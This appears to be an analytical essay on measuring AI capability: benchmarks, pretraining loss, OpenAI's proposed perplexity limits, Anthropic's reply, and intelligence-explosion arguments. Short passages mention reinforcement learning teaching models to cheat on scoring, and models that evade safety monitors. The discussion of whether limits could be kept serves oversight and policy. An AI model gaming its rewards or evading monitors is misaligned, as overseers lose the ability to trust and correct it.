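Most benchmark designers look for questions that are hard for everyone. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for easy questions that AI models get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in each family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

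The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used the six attempts to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

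A model can fail the stricter test by answering a question correctly only some of the time or by getting it wrong every time. Across all 18 models, these two kinds of failure each accounted for about half of the shortfall. But for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, most failures came from a few questions that it got wrong every time, so asking again would not help with those. It had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of answering it correctly all four times.

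About 73% of the wrong answers, across all models, were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. The images were not especially hard for people, who were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%) in an earlier, larger set of questions. On the final set, the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and algorithms. The sets differ, so only the order of the categories can be compared, but across 19 kinds of task the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This is a problem for any index that includes people, because the ECI formula gives each benchmark one difficulty for everyone.

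The exam does not show that people are more reliable than AI. Four people answered one question from each family, without calculators or other tools, and got 90.8% right, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try. This figure slightly overstates people's accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of the four answered correctly. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 out of 16 right. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 right about 21% of the time.

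Kelly and colleagues also varied how long each model could reason before answering, which comes closer to showing how abilities relate within a single model. With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon got 55.1% on mathematics and algorithms by the stricter measure and 66.8% on vision. With more, it got 97.5% and 69.9%, so the same model went from being better at vision to being much better at mathematics. Vision does not always improve more slowly, though. From Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2, vision rose by 31.9 points and mathematics by 12.5. It is hard to explain both changes as increases in one general ability, even if vision scores respond to it slowly.

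The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it included only questions that at least one model from a small panel got wrong. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so the failures are not confined to the models used to select them. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that its designers chose because people find them easy.

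### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring AI systems' generality instead of their intelligence. By generality they mean how well a system performs across a broad range of tasks. They separate this from two other assumptions: that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that a real property called intelligence explains success on them. For example, an engineer can build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without believing in "athletic intelligence". They also argue that intelligence tests are a poor guide, showing that models which do better on ARC puzzles do not always do better on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers.

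This is sensible advice for someone choosing a model for a job, but it still requires weights. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, and that distribution gives each task a weight.

They also propose a measure that takes difficulty into account. To calculate it, one sorts tasks by difficulty, plots the share that a system solves at each level, and divides 1 by the spread of the curve. A system that solves every task up to some level and none beyond it then counts as more general than one with scattered successes. However, the formula can also give a weaker system a higher score. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 scores eight times as high as one that solves everything up to difficulty 4, because its successes lie closer together. The measure therefore needs a second number for how much a system can do. It also needs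 an agreed order of difficulty, but that order seems to differ between people and models.

### Is the unevenness shrinking?

Successive models on Humanity's First Exam give some evidence that it is. The table shows the stricter scores, in per cent, for four pairs of earlier and later models, and the gap between the two subjects in percentage points.

| Models | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision | Gap |
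|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.5 to 98.3 | 73.9 to 90.2 | 18.6 to 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 70.8 to 83.3 | 30.5 to 62.4 | 40.3 to 20.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 87.0 to 97.5 | 66.7 to 69.9 | 20.3 to 27.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 69.6 to 76.8 | 29.2 to 42.0 | 40.4 to 34.8 |

The gap shrank in three of the four pairs, by about half for OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI's mathematics score had little room to rise, so its gap was bound to shrink once vision improved. Its failure rates moved further apart in relative terms. GPT-6 Astra failed 3.5 times as often on vision as on mathematics, and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly 6 times as often, though it failed less at both. For the two Claude models, the ratio fell slightly. These figures are rather uncertain because there were only 40 families in mathematics and 51 in vision.

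A test built from older models' mistakes can also make newer models' abilities look more even than they are, because developers can fix the known weaknesses and the test leaves out any new ones.

AI systems have become better at handling trick questions. SimpleBench contains more than 200 questions about everyday situations, many of them worded to mislead. Nine people averaged 83.7%, which for a time was higher than any model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9%. SimpleBench's makers have since crossed out the claim that people do better than models.

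AI systems seem to be improving more slowly at learning from experience. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Long afterwards, in July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether AI gets better at a complex board game with repeated attempts, and early results suggested that it struggles to. Epoch AI also cautions that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify, so the gap between those tasks and mathematics or programming could be growing.

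Ordinary office work often combines several of these difficulties. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index.

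## Does training AI raise a single measure of intelligence?

A capability index combines dozens of tests that a model takes after training. During pretraining, developers reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using the loss to limit how capable AI becomes, and its leaders called the loss their closest approximation of a model's IQ. The loss measures prediction precisely, but it is a good measure of intelligence only if other abilities follow it closely, and since 2024 they have followed it less closely than before.

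### What pretraining optimises

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives each possible next token a probability. Only the probability of the token that actually comes next affects the loss:

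loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.25. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 1.46. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so here it is 4.3. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss.

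OpenAI measures its models on some of its own unpublished code. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and a recent model has about 0.76, which correspond to perplexities of 2.69 and 2.14. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 47%. That seems a small change for the progress from the first ChatGPT to a model that solves open problems in mathematics.

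The loss is an average over every token in the test text, so it depends most on what is common there. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that a model can predict only by multiplying two numbers. A model that guesses gives the right digit a probability of 10%, and a model that can multiply gives it nearly 100%. Learning to multiply lowers the loss by 2.3 on that token, but by only 0.00023 when averaged over all tokens. An important new ability may therefore barely change the loss, while better guesses about punctuation could change it much more.

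### Why prediction is compression

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that the most efficient code spends −log₂(p) bits on something with probability p. It spends 1 bit on an event with a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits on one with a probability of 1/1,024. A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to this limit. Two people with identical copies of a language model could use it as follows:

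1. The sender's model gives a probability to each possible next token.
2. The sender encodes the actual token, using few bits if its probability was high and many if it was low.
3. The receiver's model produces the same probabilities, so the receiver can decode the token.
4. Both add the token to the text so far and repeat the process.

OpenAI's newer model has a loss of 0.76, or 1.10 bits per token, compared with 0.99, or 1.43 bits, for the older one, so it could compress the same code into 23% less space. The receiver also needs a copy of the model, which may be far larger than the text. But Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that the model's size becomes negligible by comparison if the sender and receiver exchange enough text.

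Some researchers think that compression and intelligence are fundamentally the same thing. The idea is plausible because compressing data means finding patterns in it. For example, someone who knows the law of gravity can store a table of planetary positions in very little space. Marcus Hutter has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, and his ideal agent, AIXI, gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. But AIXI also has to choose actions, whereas a compressor only has to predict, and an astronomer who can predict an asteroid's impact may not know how to prevent it.

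### Scaling laws and Altman's logarithm

Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked with colleagues at OpenAI to measure how the loss depends on computation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they found that if developers divide the computation efficiently between a larger model and more training, the loss roughly follows a simple formula:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and C₀ is a constant estimated from the experiments. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation (2^20).

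This formula implies that the loss would eventually approach zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at DeepMind used a formula with a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The loss was measured on different text, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's figures for code. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation lowers it to 1.75, about half the previous improvement.

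In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman claims that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Suppose a model costs $100 million and each step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources. A model one step up would cost $1 billion, two steps up $10 billion, and six steps up $100 trillion, close to the world economy's annual output.

Developers can avoid paying such sums by finding cheaper ways to get the same result, and so far they have. Altman noted in the same essay that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. Altman's rule therefore describes progress with fixed methods, and anyone who uses it to forecast AI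 must also forecast how quickly the methods will improve.

The rule is also hard to test, because it requires an interval scale for intelligence, on which equal differences in score are equal differences in intelligence, and Altman did not name one. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources on one scale, replacing each score with 10 raised to that score gives a second scale, on which intelligence grows in proportion to a power of the resources. Both scales rank all models in the same order. The rule is false if one measures intelligence by DeepMind's formula for the loss, because each tenfold increase in resources then yields a smaller gain than the one before.

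### Do better compressors score higher?

Huang and colleagues tested whether models that compress text better are also more capable. They took 31 public models and used average scores on 12 benchmarks as a stand-in for intelligence. They measured compression on the newest available web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on the text. They counted bits per character instead of bits per token because models split text into tokens differently.

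Among the 19 general-purpose models, average scores had a correlation of −0.93 with bits per character, where −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a downward-sloping line. A straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The correlations within each subject were similar, from −0.935 for knowledge and common sense to −0.953 for mathematics.

These correlations are remarkably strong for models from nine families with different designs and training data. But Huang and colleagues compared each subject's scores with compression of the matching kind of text, such as programming scores with compression of code. They warn that a model that compresses one kind of text well may not do as well on another. Their results therefore support a separate measure of compression for each kind of ability more directly than a single measure for all abilities.

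The relationship may not be a straight line either. Xianzhen Luo and colleagues tested it on code in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), using several programming languages and a wider range of tasks. They first gave the models light extra training in the format of the questions, so that unfamiliar formats would not lower their scores. They found that scores followed the logarithm of bits per character, and suggested that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. On such a curve, better compressors still score higher, but the gain from reducing 0.4 bits to 0.3 is 29% larger than the gain from reducing 0.5 to 0.4.

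Both studies concern the abilities models acquire in pretraining. Huang and colleagues left out models with further training because these no longer predict ordinary text well. They also cited a common belief that a model's intelligence stays roughly fixed after pretraining. That belief was reasonable in April 2024, but five months later OpenAI released o1-mini and an early version of o1, which reinforcement learning had made much better at mathematics and programming.

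### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using them to slow AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor on a very large amount of data. The table gives approximate losses and abilities from KIberblick's account of the essay, and perplexities calculated from those losses.

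| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that arrived with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but "transformative" |

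Pachocki favours the loss because benchmarks quickly become too easy, whereas OpenAI has used the same kind of measure for years. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) dates OpenAI's tracking to at least 2019. Pachocki also thinks falls in the loss have reliably come before new abilities. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread at the company. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

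He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). No developer would cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure. Developers test on different data, so their losses are not directly comparable. A loss does not show what a model can do. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the loss. According to KIberblick, Google DeepMind researchers showed in January 2026 that a lower perplexity does not always mean a better model.

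He also acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go, so the same drop in loss could bring very different gains in ability. If no model could ever get below 0.60 on OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If the floor were 0.66, it would remove four-fifths, and if the floor were 0.30, about a sixth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the related objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki does not claim to know which abilities will come next. The loss may be a useful warning that new abilities are coming, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can design a virus still has to test that ability.

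### Is perplexity a model's IQ?

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the proposal on 30 November. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

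A language model's loss is only loosely comparable to IQ. Unlike IQ, the loss has a true zero, which is perfect prediction. Both may help to predict performance on many other tasks, but the correlations that make IQ useful were found in people and do not apply to a language model's loss.

Perplexity is particularly unsuitable for comparing AI with people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token in two experiments, one measuring accuracy and the other perplexity. People did worse than even a small version of GPT-3 in both. By this measure, AI overtook people before ChatGPT existed, when the same models could not reliably do primary-school arithmetic. Setting a limit on how far AI exceeds people would therefore require another measure, or at least evidence of how perplexity relates to abilities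 in which people are still ahead.

### Toby Ord's doubt about the curve

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell slowly for years, then about seven times as fast after February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted a straight line to each period and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first and about 0.156 a year in the second. At the faster rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

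The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of OpenAI's testing on code. Developers now put more emphasis on code in training, so OpenAI's models could have improved at predicting code faster than at predicting other text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against Ord's explanation. He measured the perplexity of open models, which anyone can download, on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures correlated strongly, and his results hardly changed when he switched between them. However, OpenAI's models may have had a different mix of training data, and only OpenAI can test them on other text.

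OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also have distorted the curve. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer produced fewer, longer tokens, each would be harder to predict, and the losses would understate the progress at that point. This could make the early part of the curve too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

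Even an accurate curve would not confirm Altman's claim of a logarithmic relationship, because OpenAI plotted the losses against time. Raschka would like to see them plotted against the computation used in training. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the recent fall in losses came from using more computation and how much from better methods.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and argued against relying on the loss as a limit. He called the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it cannot reflect what a model gains from that stage.

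To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, probably because of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as calculations and programs, and the training algorithm makes successful approaches more likely. OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned this way to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

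GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, yet it scores 12 points lower than o3. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that the loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. Further training may make a good pretrained model much more capable.

Pretraining still appears to matter despite these figures. GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o by 10 points without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, so the lower loss probably helped. Raschka says that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and learns to use it in later training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this view. With a single attempt at each problem, models with reinforcement learning did better than the pretrained models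 they came from. With many attempts, the pretrained models caught up and often solved more. The study tested open models of 2025, and developers have since used far more reinforcement learning. A model that finds the correct answer once in 200 tries is also of little use unless that answer is easy to recognise.

Progress on the two measures also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the acceleration on its index roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which began in late 2024. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for more than a year after that, then started falling quickly in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the loss and the index both measured the same underlying quantity, we would expect progress on both to speed up at about the same time.

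### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve without any improvement in pretraining. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch's index from its pretrained model's loss and its release date. The prediction accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

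If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on the loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and effort into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate would apply in that situation. He thinks halving the speed of progress would be better than nothing, and might even be about the right amount.

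Kaplan worries that the limit might lead companies to build smaller pretrained models and use much more reinforcement learning on them, which "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted by The Rupture Brief. His concern is reasonable, because rewarding a model for outputs that score well can also teach it to cheat on the scoring. But companies have strong commercial reasons to expand reinforcement learning anyway, so the limit would cause only some of the added risk.

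### Gaming the measure and comparing laboratories

Companies usually have an incentive to make their models look better on a test than they are. A limit on how low the loss can go would reverse this incentive, since a company could develop a model for longer if the model seemed worse at prediction. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives any token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

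An inspector would notice a missing letter, but Kaplan points out that companies can move the number in subtler ways, by changing how they organise training or format the test. For example, a company could leave most code out of pretraining and add it later. The pretrained model would then predict code badly, but the finished model might still program well. Measuring the finished model's loss instead would not solve the problem, because later training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

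Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 130 on a passage. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.81, although both compress the passage equally well. With a common limit of 0.9, only the second model's loss would be low enough to cross it.

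The simple solution to this problem is to count bits per character, as Huang and colleagues did. Differences in test data are harder to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure the loss on their own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves. A shared test would have to stay secret, because companies could train on a public one. An independent evaluator could keep the text and run the test, but companies would have to give the evaluator access to their unreleased models.

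### The case for an imperfect measure

Some people who know these problems well still want companies to publish their losses. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". He thinks the loss captures at most half of the picture, but he supports publishing it because the change between a company's successive models is informative even if nobody can compare losses across companies.

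The alternatives to limiting the loss have defects too. Some earlier proposals would have limited the computation used in training, but Anthropic's 2026 models show how far companies can progress without using more of it. A limit on the loss would be harder to avoid this way, because the loss falls when methods improve. An index score taken after all training would include the effects of reinforcement learning, but it depends on which benchmarks are chosen and how much reasoning the testers allow.

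Kaplan would use three measures together: an index of capability after training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, he also wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the results. Pachocki's proposal allows for measurements besides perplexity, so the two men may disagree less than their exchange suggests. The evasion tests seem especially valuable because both proposals aim to ensure that people can still monitor AI. A model with an ordinary loss and an ordinary index score could still be unusually good at evading monitors, and a limit on either number alone would not stop a company from using it.

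## Can intelligence raise itself, and is there a ceiling?

Kaplan wants to track, among other things, how much AI speeds up AI research. This is central to the oldest argument for superintelligence, which is that if machines can improve machines, and the improved ones are better at doing so, AI might far surpass human ability. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research in at least one company, but it is much less certain how long this can continue.

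### Good's argument and Chalmers's premise

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and so on, so machine intelligence would explode.

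The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. If people built the first such machine and it designs better than they do, it can probably build something better than itself, and so can its successor. But improvements can continue forever and still add up to little. If the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21%.

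In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a thousandfold in 73 generations. To support the thesis, Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was only a relatively small amount better at design than an average person, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have created nothing of importance. Chalmers accepted that the thesis might be false, and thought that denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument.

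### Three kinds of feedback

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = c × I^k

Here I is intelligence on some scale, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and c is a constant. The exponent k sets how strongly the current level of intelligence affects that speed. The table shows how long each doubling takes if I starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 50% a year.

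| k | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 37 years |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 17 hours |

When k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When k equals 1, growth is exponential. When k is above 1, doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. If k is 2, I becomes infinite after two years.

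Chalmers's thesis gives k = 1 if every generation takes equally long to build. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gets a higher value by defining the rate of improvement as the design effort applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort rises in proportion to I and recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², so k = 2. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that in Bostrom's illustration, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and the curve becomes infinite at 18 months.

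Nothing physical grows to infinity, so a hyperbolic curve must stop fitting the data at some point. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to the world's population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in AI to flatten into an S-shaped curve long before a singularity, but nobody knows where the flattening would start. A thousandfold gain before then would still support most of what Good wrote.

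### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that their intelligence would then grow quickly for long enough to produce an explosion. He considers the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt it.

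One obstacle to self-improvement is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort to sustain in 2014 as in 1971. This increase weakens Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving a system), because he assumed that computers had improved at the pace of Moore's law with roughly constant effort.

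Harder ideas would not necessarily stop an explosion, though, because research capacity could grow faster than the difficulty. Suppose a company uses AI systems as researchers, and they double the efficiency of their own software, so that the company can run twice as many of them on the same computers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, it takes only three-quarters as long. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 9 and the third less than 7, and if this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead took three times as much work as the last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, and progress would keep slowing.

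The number of AI researchers could grow very fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) rises about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after a little more than a year, whereas the chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort that much. Thorstad replies that easy discoveries are scarce because of the problem itself, no matter who works on it. That is true, but more researchers can still solve a harder problem in less time.

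His objection about bottlenecks seems stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips. A commenter on Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's research similarly points out that if programmers spend half their time on other work that they cannot skip or speed up, even instant coding can at most double their output. The four-year explosion above assumes no such bottlenecks, though even a tenfold speed-up would be dramatic.

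There are also physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they cannot shrink much further. Better software could keep improving AI for some time without smaller transistors, but it has limits too.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's use of Turing as an example. Turing is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy improvements were plentiful, so his example cannot show that gains would stay proportionate over many generations. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can avoid this second problem by restating his thesis in terms of design ability alone, but that narrows his conclusion. A machine that keeps getting better at AI research becomes a superintelligence only if the gains spread to medicine, law and everything else.

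### The curve depends on the scale

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

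Whether those gains look linear depends partly on the units. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as that opponent. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 400 rating points every decade. In the same games, its rating grows linearly, the ratio of its score to its opponent's grows exponentially (from 1 to 10 to 100), and its share of the total score flattens out (from 50% to 91% to 99%).

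The feedback equation has the same problem. If I doubles every year, its base-10 logarithm rises by about 0.3 every year, so exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on the other. A change of scale can even remove a singularity. In the example with k at 2, I becomes infinite after two years, but 1 − 1/I rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the same period. As with Altman's logarithmic rule, a ranking of systems alone is not enough to determine which scale is right.

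Claims about the speed of progress therefore need an observable measure, such as when an AI system will first complete a month-long research project unaided, or how many months it takes to halve the computation needed for a given result. These measures do not depend on how anyone assigns numbers to intelligence.

Whether progress appears to have sped up can also depend on the measure. The speed-up that came with reasoning models appears on three of Epoch AI's metrics but not on a fourth, which is based on WeirdML, a test in which models program solutions to unusual machine-learning problems. These metrics differ in their tasks as well as their units, so the different results could also mean that some abilities began improving faster and others did not.

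### The evidence of 2026

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from a study of Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though it had free access to Anthropic's models.

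The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The factor also depends on each point on the index representing the same amount of real improvement. If a point near the top represented half as much as one lower down, nearly all the acceleration would disappear.

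METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice that pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

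Outsiders cannot check the whole case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models could also be explained by a single jump in progress, with its Mythos model, and the old rate otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. He also reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation.

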